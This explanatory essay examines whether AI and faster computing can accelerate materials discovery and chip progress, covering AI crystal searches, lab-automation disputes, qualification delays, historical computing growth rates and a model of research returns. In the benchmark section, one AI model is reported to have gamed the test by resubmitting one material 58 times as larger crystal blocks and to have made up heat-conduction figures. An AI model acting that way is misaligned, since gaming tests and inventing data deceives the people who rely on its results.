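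Changes in patent law may account for some of the increase. Jones therefore also used a count of "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. In computers and electronics, the number of these patents grew by 9.1% a year from 1950 to 2002. This evidence covers inventions of every kind, so it supports thin tails in general but can't be used to identify the tail for any particular material.

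The assumption that trials are independent also fails for real materials. Compounds with similar ingredients often behave similarly, so a long list of them is less varied than it looks. If recipes came in groups of 1,000 that behaved alike, 5.4 billion recipes would amount to 5.4 million independent trials. With an exponential tail, the improvement over 1,000 independent trials would then be a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2. Similarity also helps searchers, though, because one success suggests where to look next and one failure can rule out a whole group. Jones leaves the effects of similarity to later work but expects the results to carry over if the similarity fades quickly.

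### Why the number of ingredients must keep rising

If the tail is exponential and laboratories double the total number of trials, *K*, every year, ln *K* rises by 0.69 a year. At 1,000 trials, the next doubling improves the best result by 10%. At 5.4 billion trials, about 22 years later, the next doubling improves it by only 3%. The best result rises by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth shrinks towards zero.

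Jones's solution is to let the number of ingredients grow. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* recipes, and one more ingredient doubles the total. Then

ln *K* = *N* ln 2,

so the best result grows in proportion to *N*. If the number of ingredients rises by 3% a year, so does the best result.

The shape of the tail again matters a lot. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage, a normal distribution makes progress grow steadily at half that percentage. With the thinner Gompertz tail, progress grows by a constant amount, so its percentage growth falls. With a lognormal distribution, its percentage growth rises. A growing stock of ingredients can therefore produce any of the patterns in the earlier feedback example, depending on how rare outstanding results are.

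If only elements count as ingredients, growth soon stops. Eighty elements allow 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations, even before anyone varies the proportions. If the distribution of results has an exponential tail, testing all of them would give a best result only about eight times as good as the best of the first 1,000 trials. Moving from 60 elements to 80 would improve the best result by a third. With a fixed list of ingredients and a thin tail, improvement becomes very slow long before the recipes run out. This slowdown is a stronger argument from finite elements than the prospect of running out of recipes.

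### Whether compounds and structures count as ingredients

Jones allows new ideas to become ingredients for later ones, which makes the number of combinations effectively infinite. Nobody could have invented the smartphone before telephones, radio and semiconductors, for example. In chip manufacturing, too, engineers have gained new things to combine without needing new elements. The layered mirrors in an extreme ultraviolet machine combine two long-familiar elements, molybdenum and silicon. The mirrors became parts of a machine that, in Jones's account, weighs 180 tons and draws on 5,000 suppliers, and that machine made smaller transistors possible.

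But a compound counts as a new ingredient only when engineers use it in something larger. Romer's list already includes the four-element compounds as recipes, so discovering one doesn't lengthen the list. A small change in composition hardly makes a new ingredient either, if the new version behaves like the old one.

Space is a tighter constraint. A gate insulator 2 nm thick has room for only a few layers of atoms, and thinner channels and narrower wires leave even less room. This already limits how many useful structures engineers can build inside a transistor. A package of chips or a whole computer can hold more parts, although each one adds cost and heat. Engineers are therefore more likely to keep finding new parts to add to systems than new materials to use inside a single transistor.

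In Jones's model, each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes that someone must evaluate. Jones argues that people can reject bad ideas quickly, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. The charge rule that Davies and colleagues applied similarly filters out unlikely compounds. Work on the remaining candidates can still take years, as it did at Intel, which took about eleven years to get from its first research on new gate insulators to a product.

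The number of ingredients grows in Jones's model according to

d*N*/d*t* = *αR*^*λ* *N*^*φ*,

where *R* is the number of researchers, *α* and *λ* describe how productive they are, and *φ* measures how much the existing ingredients help in adding new ones. The exponent *φ* plays the same role as *k* in the earlier feedback example. Jones assumes that it is below 1. In that case a constant number of researchers would add ingredients at a falling percentage rate, and steady growth requires more researchers every year. In the long run, ingredients grow at *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times the growth rate of the research workforce. With *λ* = 1 and *φ* = 0, a workforce growing by 2% a year gives 2% growth in ingredients, and with *φ* = 0.5 it gives 4%.

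Better computers could do some of the researchers' work, which would act like an increase in *R* in this equation, or make existing knowledge more useful for finding new ingredients, which would raise *φ*. Either change would speed up the search for new structures without raising the limit on a bounded property.

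## AI searches for new materials

Since 2023, AI models have predicted hundreds of thousands of new stable crystals, but laboratories have made only a small number of them. No chipmaker appears to have announced a production chip containing a material found with AI.

### From a proposed crystal to a factory material

A program first generates a candidate crystal. It may swap one element in a known compound for a similar one, or use a generative model to produce a new arrangement of atoms. A separate model, trained on past calculations, then estimates the crystal's energy.

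The energy matters because a compound tends to break down if the same atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other substances. Researchers therefore calculate

Δ = *E*(compound) − *E*(best competing mixture),

usually per atom. If Δ is negative, the compound should be stable. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, give the example of barium titanate. Barium oxide and titanium dioxide release 262 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom when they combine to form it, so the compound easily beats a mixture of those two. It must also beat every other possible mixture, including mixtures of compounds that nobody has thought of yet.

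The learned model imitates density functional theory, a slower calculation that uses quantum mechanics to work out how electrons spread through a crystal. Researchers check the best candidates with this slower calculation, but its typical errors are tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds pass. The calculation also normally describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero.

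After that, someone has to make the compound, measure it and qualify it. Qualification means showing that a factory can deposit the material evenly on whole wafers, that it survives the later manufacturing steps and that it will last for years in a chip. The times below are rough.

| Step | Typical time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a crystal | Seconds | Computing |
| Predict its energy with a learned model | Seconds | Computing |
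| Check it with density functional theory | Hours | Computing |
| Make a sample | Hours to weeks | Heating and the movement of atoms |
| Measure the sample | Hours to days | Instruments and interpretation |
| Qualify it for a factory | Years | Process development, test wafers and ageing tests |

Computing speeds up the first three steps directly. It also helps with measurement, because software can compare a sample's data with thousands of known structures. But better computers don't make a furnace work faster. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted each sample's ingredients together in a few minutes, but kept some samples at 1,000 °C for a week so that the atoms could settle into place.

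### GNoME's list of stable crystals

The best-known search is GNoME, by Google DeepMind. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to those in earlier databases. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when they were also compared with one another. Together with the known compounds that remained stable, they raised the number of stable crystals from 48,000 to 421,000.

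GNoME contains a feedback loop. In each of six rounds, the model picked candidates, density functional theory calculations checked them, and the results became training data for the next model. The share of picked structures that passed the check rose from less than 6% at first to more than 80% by the end.

The loop has diminishing returns because the model's error falls as a power of the amount of data, so each halving of the error requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. The final error was 11 meV per atom, already smaller than the typical error of density functional theory. More training on the same kind of calculation would make the model better at predicting the results, but wouldn't correct errors in the calculations.

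Some materials on the list are relevant to chips. GNoME raised the number of layered crystals predicted to be stable from about 1,000 to about 52,000. One layered crystal, molybdenum disulfide, is a candidate for atom-thin transistor channels, but most layered crystals would make poor channels.

Merchant and colleagues also found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others.

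Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They picked ten entries at random and matched each one to a known structure type. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11% of the list, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, technetium and plutonium, which chips can't use.

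Their main objection concerns disorder. One GNoME entry contains terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in the proportions 1:1:1:2, with the terbium and samarium atoms in separate positions. The two elements are so chemically similar that in a real sample they would almost certainly share positions at random, giving the crystal the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

Mixing two elements in equal numbers lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 for each mixed atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is 76 meV. Two of every five atoms in the compound are terbium or samarium, so mixing them lowers the free energy by 30 meV per atom of the crystal. The ordered version would form only if its energy were more than 30 meV per atom below that of the mixed version, which is unlikely for two such similar elements. A calculation at absolute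 zero omits this effect because *T* is zero.

### A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

A-Lab, at Berkeley, automated the laboratory steps. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure the products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms are arranged from the angles at which they scatter X-rays. Software then checks whether the target compound has formed and, if it hasn't, changes the recipe. In 2023 the A-Lab team claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

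Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two-thirds were probably known disordered compounds that the software had misidentified as the ordered versions on its target list. They also judged that automated analysis of diffraction patterns wasn't yet reliable.

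The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*. They analysed the patterns again by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, but it counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

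Diffraction can't always settle such disputes. Iron and cobalt atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, because they differ by only one electron. Di Gianluca and colleagues calculated that, for two compounds containing both metals, the lines revealing an ordered arrangement would be at most 0.04% as strong as the main line. The data therefore fitted ordered and disordered arrangements equally well.

Neither side disputes that robots can make inorganic compounds without human help. Robots save labour and can work overnight, which is useful even when the compounds are already known.

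### MatterGen's attempt to design for a property

GNoME searched for stable crystals first, with their uses to be determined later. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, starts with the property a user wants and adjusts a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal likely to have that property.

Microsoft's *MatterGen* compares generating new structures with screening a database as ways to find crystals that are very hard to compress. Screening levelled off at about 40 new candidates because it ran out of entries. The model passed 100 within 175 density functional theory calculations and was still finding more. Generation can therefore find candidates outside an existing database, but it can't change how hard to compress a crystal can be.

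The team made one of the materials MatterGen proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its target bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, was 200 gigapascals (GPa). Microsoft reports a measured value of 169 GPa.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the sample was essentially a compound first reported in 1971. MatterGen's training data included that compound as an ordered crystal, although the real one is disordered. The known compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, so the search produced a slightly worse version of an existing material. Juelsholt found no earlier reports of MatterGen's other publicly available compounds, apart from some disordered iron oxides.

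### How often predicted compounds form

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues reported a stricter test. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. Eight formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Three of the eight had appeared in earlier papers, and three were entirely new compounds, each containing platinum.

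The table compares this with four other tests. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite the results of the groups led by Gautier, Prein and Narayan.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Made, by the team's own count | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Narayan | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |

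Gautier's group did so well partly because it searched a single family of compounds that chemists already understood. Its purest products also passed the energy test by at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in the 2026 test.

The databases often disagree about stability. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

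Better filters could save a lot of laboratory work. Of Di Gianluca and colleagues' 34 targets, 11 met three conditions. Their chance of being disordered was below 20% according to a model, a database listed them as stable, and a simulation of their vibrations showed that slightly displaced atoms would return to their places. Eight of these 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. With the filters, the team would have needed 1.4 attempts per success instead of 4.3. But the combination of filters is based on the same 34 results, so it still needs to be tested on new compounds.

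### AI agents that plan experiments

General-purpose AI models can now do much of the planning. Pires and colleagues connected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to a database of about 15 million calculations, several learned models, and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions between pairs of stable compounds. Computing the table took 15,533 hours of processor time, which would be less than a day on a machine with 1,000 cores.

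Researchers asked an AI agent for a cheap, non-toxic and untried solar-cell material, and it took 4 minutes and 20 seconds to respond. The agent dropped its first choice, a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur, because the reaction to make it would release only 6 meV per atom, too little to stop the strontium and tin from mixing at random at furnace temperatures. It then chose a compound of strontium, zinc and phosphorus that chemists had made once, in 2011, but apparently never tried in a solar cell. When the same agent had only web search, it proposed materials that the literature already discussed.

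The reaction table shows how quickly a computer can narrow a search. For barium titanate, it contains 23.4 million pairs of possible ingredients with the right elements. Of these, 688,006 would put all the barium and titanium into the product, but only 284 would also leave a by-product that a laboratory could easily remove. Choosing among them takes practical knowledge. When Pires and colleagues ranked reactions by the energy released, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients that chemists use, because the reactions that release the most energy tend to involve substances that nobody handles in air.

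Liam Fedus, a co-founder of the start-up Periodic Labs, thinks AI should move into laboratories after mathematics, according to *ChatGPT Co-creator Liam Fedus: After Mathematics, AI Should Go to the Lab* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Machine Heart. Periodic Labs and a competitor, Lila Sciences, are building laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Progress may be slower than in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Pires and colleagues point out that checking a synthesis takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

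There is little good evidence on how much AI speeds up a working laboratory. In 2024 an MIT student claimed in a paper that AI had brought large productivity gains to a company's materials laboratory, but MIT disowned the paper in 2025.

### Searches aimed at chips

Stacked chips need an insulator that carries heat away. In 2026 the start-up Discovered Materials, which looks for chip materials, used its *Material Discovery Bench* to test whether seven AI models could find one. A candidate had to conduct heat at more than 20 watts per metre per kelvin, over ten times as well as silicon dioxide. It also had to have a dielectric constant below 10 and be stiff enough.

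The models found more than 500 candidates that passed the computer checks, but only one had a plausible recipe. The next table gives the grades for the four models whose recipes the company reports in detail. An AI assigned the grades using criteria written by thin-film specialists.

| Model | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
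| Claude Fable 5 | 160 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 222 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The published counts for two of the models add up to slightly more than their totals, which hardly changes the result. Some models also cheated. Claude Fable 5, for example, submitted one material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of the same crystal, and it made up heat-conduction figures for another series of entries. The test doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Pires and colleagues used, so it may understate what AI can do now. The company is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe.

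AI has so far helped more with known ingredients for gate insulators than with new ones. In *AI-driven Inverse Design of Complex Oxide Thin Films for Semiconductor Devices*, Gu, Le and colleagues (2026) used MatterGen to generate 10,000 crystal structures of hafnium, zirconium and oxygen. Of these, 2,212 were stable enough to be plausible, and 991 of those had about two oxygen atoms for each metal atom. Another model predicted that more zirconium would strengthen the material's response to an electric field but narrow its band gap, which makes an insulator leakier.

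The group then grew films by atomic layer deposition, the method chip factories use, and the results supported the predictions. This test was important because AI models learn mainly from thick crystals, and the surfaces of a film a few nanometres thick can change its form. The 991 crystals still reflected the training data, as 697 of them contained equal amounts of hafnium and zirconium, the most common mixture in the database.

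Transistor channels and wires need thin films, and the best niobium phosphide films for wiring are mostly amorphous, so a list of perfect crystals such as GNoME's would not have predicted how they behave. Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, are mostly polymers, which GNoME's list doesn't cover.

Chip suppliers are nevertheless investing. *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* (Dina, 2026) reports that the British start-up CuspAI raised $450 million and formed an alliance with more than 45 partners. The partners include the photoresist makers JSR and Fujifilm and the equipment makers Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, according to *CuspAI Launches "AI Materials Foundry" Plan* (IT Home, 2026). Such companies could test a promising material on factory equipment, which most academic groups can't do.

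### Why adoption takes years

Chemists knew about copper, hafnium oxide and molybdenum long before chipmakers adopted them. Learning to use them was the slow part. Intel, for example, spent eleven years working on hafnium oxide. In 2011, researchers made a good transistor with a single layer of molybdenum disulfide as its channel, and imec's roadmap puts such channels in chips around 2040.

Cheetham and Seshadri see a similar pattern across materials science, where most breakthroughs came from exploring compounds that were already known. AI may therefore help chipmakers more by finding new uses for known compounds than by discovering new ones.

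Some of the delay comes from ageing tests. Engineers can't wait to see whether wiring meets the standard of ten years at 135 °C, so they heat the wires further to make them fail sooner. For many kinds of failure, ageing speeds up by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *T*₁ is the absolute temperature in use, *T*₂ is the temperature of the test and *E* is the energy barrier that atoms must cross for the damage to occur. If *E* is 0.9 electronvolts, wires at 250 °C age about 280 times as fast as wires at 135 °C, so a 13-day test represents ten years. If *E* is 0.7, the factor is only 79 and the test takes 46 days. Engineers don't know *E* for a new material beforehand, so they have to test at several temperatures and wait for the failures. A much hotter test would be quicker but might cause damage that never happens in normal use.

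These tests take weeks or months, but qualification takes years because engineers have to change the process after a failure and then make new test wafers. An advanced wafer can take months to make.

### If discovery were 100 times faster

Suppose that discovery takes *D* years and qualification takes *Q* years. If computing makes discovery *s* times faster, the total becomes

*D*/*s* + *Q*.

The table shows what happens to an eleven-year project when *s* is 100.

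| Discovery | Qualification | New total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 10.01 years | 1.1-fold |
| 4 years | 7 years | 7.04 years | 1.6-fold |
| 7 years | 4 years | 4.07 years | 2.7-fold |
| 10 years | 1 year | 1.1 years | 10-fold |

The third row roughly fits Intel's gate insulator, which took about seven years to reach working transistors and about four more to reach production. Even instant discovery would have made that project only 2.75 times as fast. The example also overstates how much AI could have helped, because much of the first seven years was laboratory work that computers couldn't have sped up a hundredfold.

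Companies can qualify several materials at once, so new materials could reach factories more often even if qualifying each one took just as long. That would require more engineers and test wafers. Finding more candidates would also bring diminishing returns. If the quality of candidates has an exponential tail, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 would make the best one about two-thirds better.

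AI would save more time if it could predict how a film will grow and why it will fail. Even a complete list of stable crystals wouldn't have revealed the gaps in Intel's early insulator films.

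## The long record of computing speed and its rising research cost

If better computers helped engineers enough to speed up progress, the yearly growth rate of computing speed should have risen over the past century. It jumped in the 1940s and again in the 1980s, but fell for long stretches between and after those jumps. From the 1970s, the chip industry needed far more research to maintain the same pace.

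### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil plotted how much computing $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards. He estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

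Five technologies in turn continued this trend: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes. Kurzweil argued that each technology improves quickly, slows down near its limits and is replaced by another, which engineers develop using existing machines. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers used computers to work out many of the details. If he is right, engineers who run out of ways to improve one technology will simply move on to the next.

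Kurzweil also put the argument into equations. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumed that each feeds the other in simple proportion:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*.

In Kurzweil's model, the feedback loop alone gives steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates only when he also assumes that spending on computing, *N*, grows exponentially. The equation then becomes d*W*/d*t* = *abNW*, and knowledge grows at the rate *abN*, which rises with spending.

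In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi found that chips hadn't followed the popular versions of Moore's law, such as a doubling every 18 months. A year later he argued that the history of computing didn't support Kurzweil's claims of exponential growth and acceleration either. Kurzweil replied that Tuomi had concentrated on narrow measures of chips instead of price-performance, and that growth was exponential whatever the exact doubling time. That is a reasonable defence of exponential growth, but a constant doubling time of any length would be evidence against acceleration.

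### Growth rates by period

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. He assigned a speed of 1 to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds. By 2006, a dollar bought roughly seven trillion times as much computing as it would have bought from that person.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended this approach to 2022. They used Epoch AI's data on GPUs and standard tests of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in most computers. Both studies report logarithmic growth rates, which the table converts into ordinary percentages. The rows for all computers come from Nordhaus's figures.

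| Machines | Period | Yearly growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computers | Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| | 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| | 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| | 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| | 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| | 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 years |
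| | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 years |

Growth jumped around 1944, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. It then slowed for forty years, which Nordhaus couldn't explain, and jumped again after 1985. Part of the second jump could come from his use of different tests for newer machines. But clock speed, a much simpler measure, shows the same pattern. The typical machine's clock speed rose by about 4% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s, and by about 35% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s.

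CPUs improved more slowly after 2005, when Dennard scaling had ended and clock speeds stalled. The figure of 3% a year since 2015 is an average of four tests, and in one of them the cost of computing rose by 15% a year. Without that test, the average is about 9%. GPUs did better but slowed too. When Coyle and Hampton combined the two, growth from 2015 to 2022 was between 4% and 21% a year, depending on how much weight they gave to GPUs. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year covers only AI chips since 2023.

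Other records don't show this slowdown. In a series described by the research group AI Impacts, which Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended to 2014, instructions per second per dollar grew by about 56% a year from 1940 and by 77% a year from 2000 to 2014. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, extends Kurzweil's plot to 2023 and argues that the trend has held. Such plots depend heavily on the choice of machines. For example, switching from CPUs to GPUs would make the line rise faster than either kind of chip did.

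### One jump or continuous acceleration

The case for continuous acceleration depends heavily on the years before the Second World War. *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998) reports a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, or 19% a year, and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, or 41% a year. By the 1990s, the machines in Moravec's data were improving a thousandfold per decade, or 100% a year. Nordhaus found hardly any progress before the war, so his record looks more like a single large jump followed by ups and downs.

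Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the question statistically. They took six records from a database that Christopher Magee had compiled with Heebyung Koh, covering data storage, data transmission and calculation, each with and without its cost. They kept only the machines that set a record in their time. Then they fitted a curve that obeys

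d*y*/d*t* = *ay*^*k*,

where *y* is performance. This is the earlier example of a feedback loop in continuous form, with *k* again measuring the strength of the loop. In all six records *k* was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, so doubling times were getting shorter.

But a curve with two periods of steady exponential growth and a break between them fitted five of the six records slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Kurzweil's version, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, did slightly worse than the first curve in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues could reject a single exponential trend, but the differences between these curves were too small to tell a one-time change of pace from continuous acceleration. The fits also miss nearly all of the later slowdown in CPUs, because Koh and Magee had published their database by 2006.

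According to AI Impacts, Nordhaus's record and Koh and Magee's both draw on Moravec's data, so they are not fully independent. All the records show that computing improved much faster after World War II than before it. Since then, growth has sped up and slowed down as technologies changed, and the CPU figures are evidence against any law that the growth rate must keep rising.

### Eighteen times the research effort

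Steady growth can also require more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares Moore's law with the research behind it. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing 41% a year (35% as a logarithmic rate). Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity, the percentage improvement per researcher, therefore fell to an eighteenth of its starting value, declining by 6.8% a year and halving about every ten years.

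The group measured research effort in "effective researchers", the number of graduates that research spending could have hired, rather than a headcount. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If companies hire less able people as they expand, and pay them less, each of them adds less to the measure.

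The blog Nintil gives a smaller example from the same data, covering only TSMC and the equipment makers.

| | 1995 | 2015 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | $81 million | $1,263 million | 15.6-fold |
| Average graduate income | $48,450 | $92,898 | 1.9-fold |
| Effective researchers | 1,675 | 13,600 | 8.1-fold |

The method has weaknesses. It applies American incomes to companies in Taiwan and Europe, and it counts money spent on laboratory equipment as if it paid for researchers. The total also depends on which research counts as chip research. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 only 8% were. When Bloom and colleagues scaled each company's research by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold. When they counted Intel alone, effort rose 347-fold, because in 1971 Intel was a new company with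 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

These results are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's equation, in which growth rises in proportion to spending. If chip research had worked that way, an 18-fold increase in effort would have made transistor counts double about every six weeks by 2014. The comparison is loose because Kurzweil's *N* covers spending on computing in general, but the gap between the predicted and actual rates is very large.

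### Objections to the measurement

In *Must-Read*, DeLong (2017) found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal result of constant effort. He was responding to an early draft that estimated a 25-fold increase in researchers. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would therefore add 32 million times as much density as the first, and DeLong was not surprised that it would take 25 times as many researchers.

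In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. The data don't show which definition is right. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

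Guzey and colleagues also argue that four plausible assumptions could wipe out the increase in effort. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold. If half of the remaining research went into products such as solar cells and sensors, it falls to 4-fold. If the best engineers also moved to software and the average semiconductor researcher became a quarter as productive, the increase disappears. If ageing companies also became half as efficient, effective effort would have fallen by half. Only the first step rests on a calculation from the chip data, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the required effort stayed constant.

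Nintil rechecked the data with different companies and with consumer prices instead of incomes. Research productivity fell in every case. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

### A model of research and progress

The argument about what counts as an idea disappears if one compares doublings of performance with doublings of effort. Let *A* be performance and *S* research effort. Jones's equation for the growth of ingredients then becomes

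d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(1−*β*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at any given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent *β* (beta), which is 1 − *φ* in the earlier version, measures how quickly further percentage gains become harder as performance rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

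growth rate of *A* = *c* · *S*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*).

For growth to stay steady, *S*^*λ* must rise exactly as fast as *A*^*β*, which gives the returns to research,

*r* = *λ*/*β* = (growth rate of *A*)/(growth rate of *S*).

From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times, while effort doubled 4.2 times, so *r* is about 5. The next table gives *r* for other ways of counting effort.

| Research counted | Increase in effort | Doublings of effort | Returns to research, *r* |
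|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor share of each company's research | 8-fold | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and newer firms | 26-fold | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 8.4 | 2.5 |

Bloom and colleagues assume that *λ* is 1, which makes *β* about 0.2, the lowest value of any case in which they found diminishing returns. For the American economy as a whole *β* is 3.4, and for maize it is between 4.5 and 7.2. Both give values of *r* well below 1. The productivity of chip research fell quickly because the industry expanded that research quickly, even though each doubling of effort achieved far more than it did in farming.

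The model also implies, roughly, that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, with *β* at 0.2, the number of transistors would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014. It actually grew about three-million-fold, so more than half of the doublings depended on the growth in research effort. This supports the suspicion that chips would have improved more slowly on Magee's 1965 budget.

### When machines do the research

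Suppose machines could do all the research, and that the amount they did rose in proportion to their own performance. Then *S* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

If *λ* is larger than *β*, meaning *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as *A* rises. Growth is steady when *r* is 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1. The same data can therefore show both that research productivity fell 18-fold and that returns to research are several times higher than they need to be for growth to accelerate.

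The table shows how long each doubling would take. In every row, growth starts at a rate that would double performance in two years if the rate stayed constant.

| Research effort | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (*β* = 0.2) | 2.1 years | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Growing as it did from 1971 to 2014 | 2.0 years | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Proportional to *A*, *r* = 5 (*λ* = 1, *β* = 0.2) | 1.5 years | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
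| Proportional to *A*, *r* = 5 (*λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.08) | 1.8 years | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Proportional to *A*, *r* = 0.5 (*λ* = 1, *β* = 2) | 2.9 years | 5.8 | 11.5 | 23 | 46 |

In the third row, performance would become infinite after 3.6 years, which is impossible, so the model must break down before then. The third and fourth rows have the same *r* but very different speeds. *r* determines whether growth accelerates, and *λ* strongly affects how fast.

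The chip industry already had a weaker loop of this kind. Better chips brought in more revenue, which paid for more research. Research effort (*S*) doubled 4.2 times while performance (*A*) doubled 21.5 times, so *S* rose roughly as *A*^0.2. If *S* rises as *A*^*e*, growth accelerates when *e* times *r* is above 1. Here *e* is 0.2 and *r* is 5, so the product is 1 and growth is steady. The product has to be 1 because the calculation of *r* assumed steady growth. Machines that did all the research would raise *e* from 0.2 to 1.

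### What the threshold assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that machines can replace every part of the research. The number of effective researchers in the data represents all of the industry's research spending, including test wafers, furnaces and measuring instruments. If faster computers speed up only the thinking, *S* rises much less than *A*.

The calculation also treats transistor count as if it were computing per dollar. Machine researchers can multiply on a fixed budget only if each new generation of chips runs more of them for the same money, and more transistors don't guarantee that. CPU computing per dollar grew only about 3% a year from 2015 to 2022, according to the figures in the first table.

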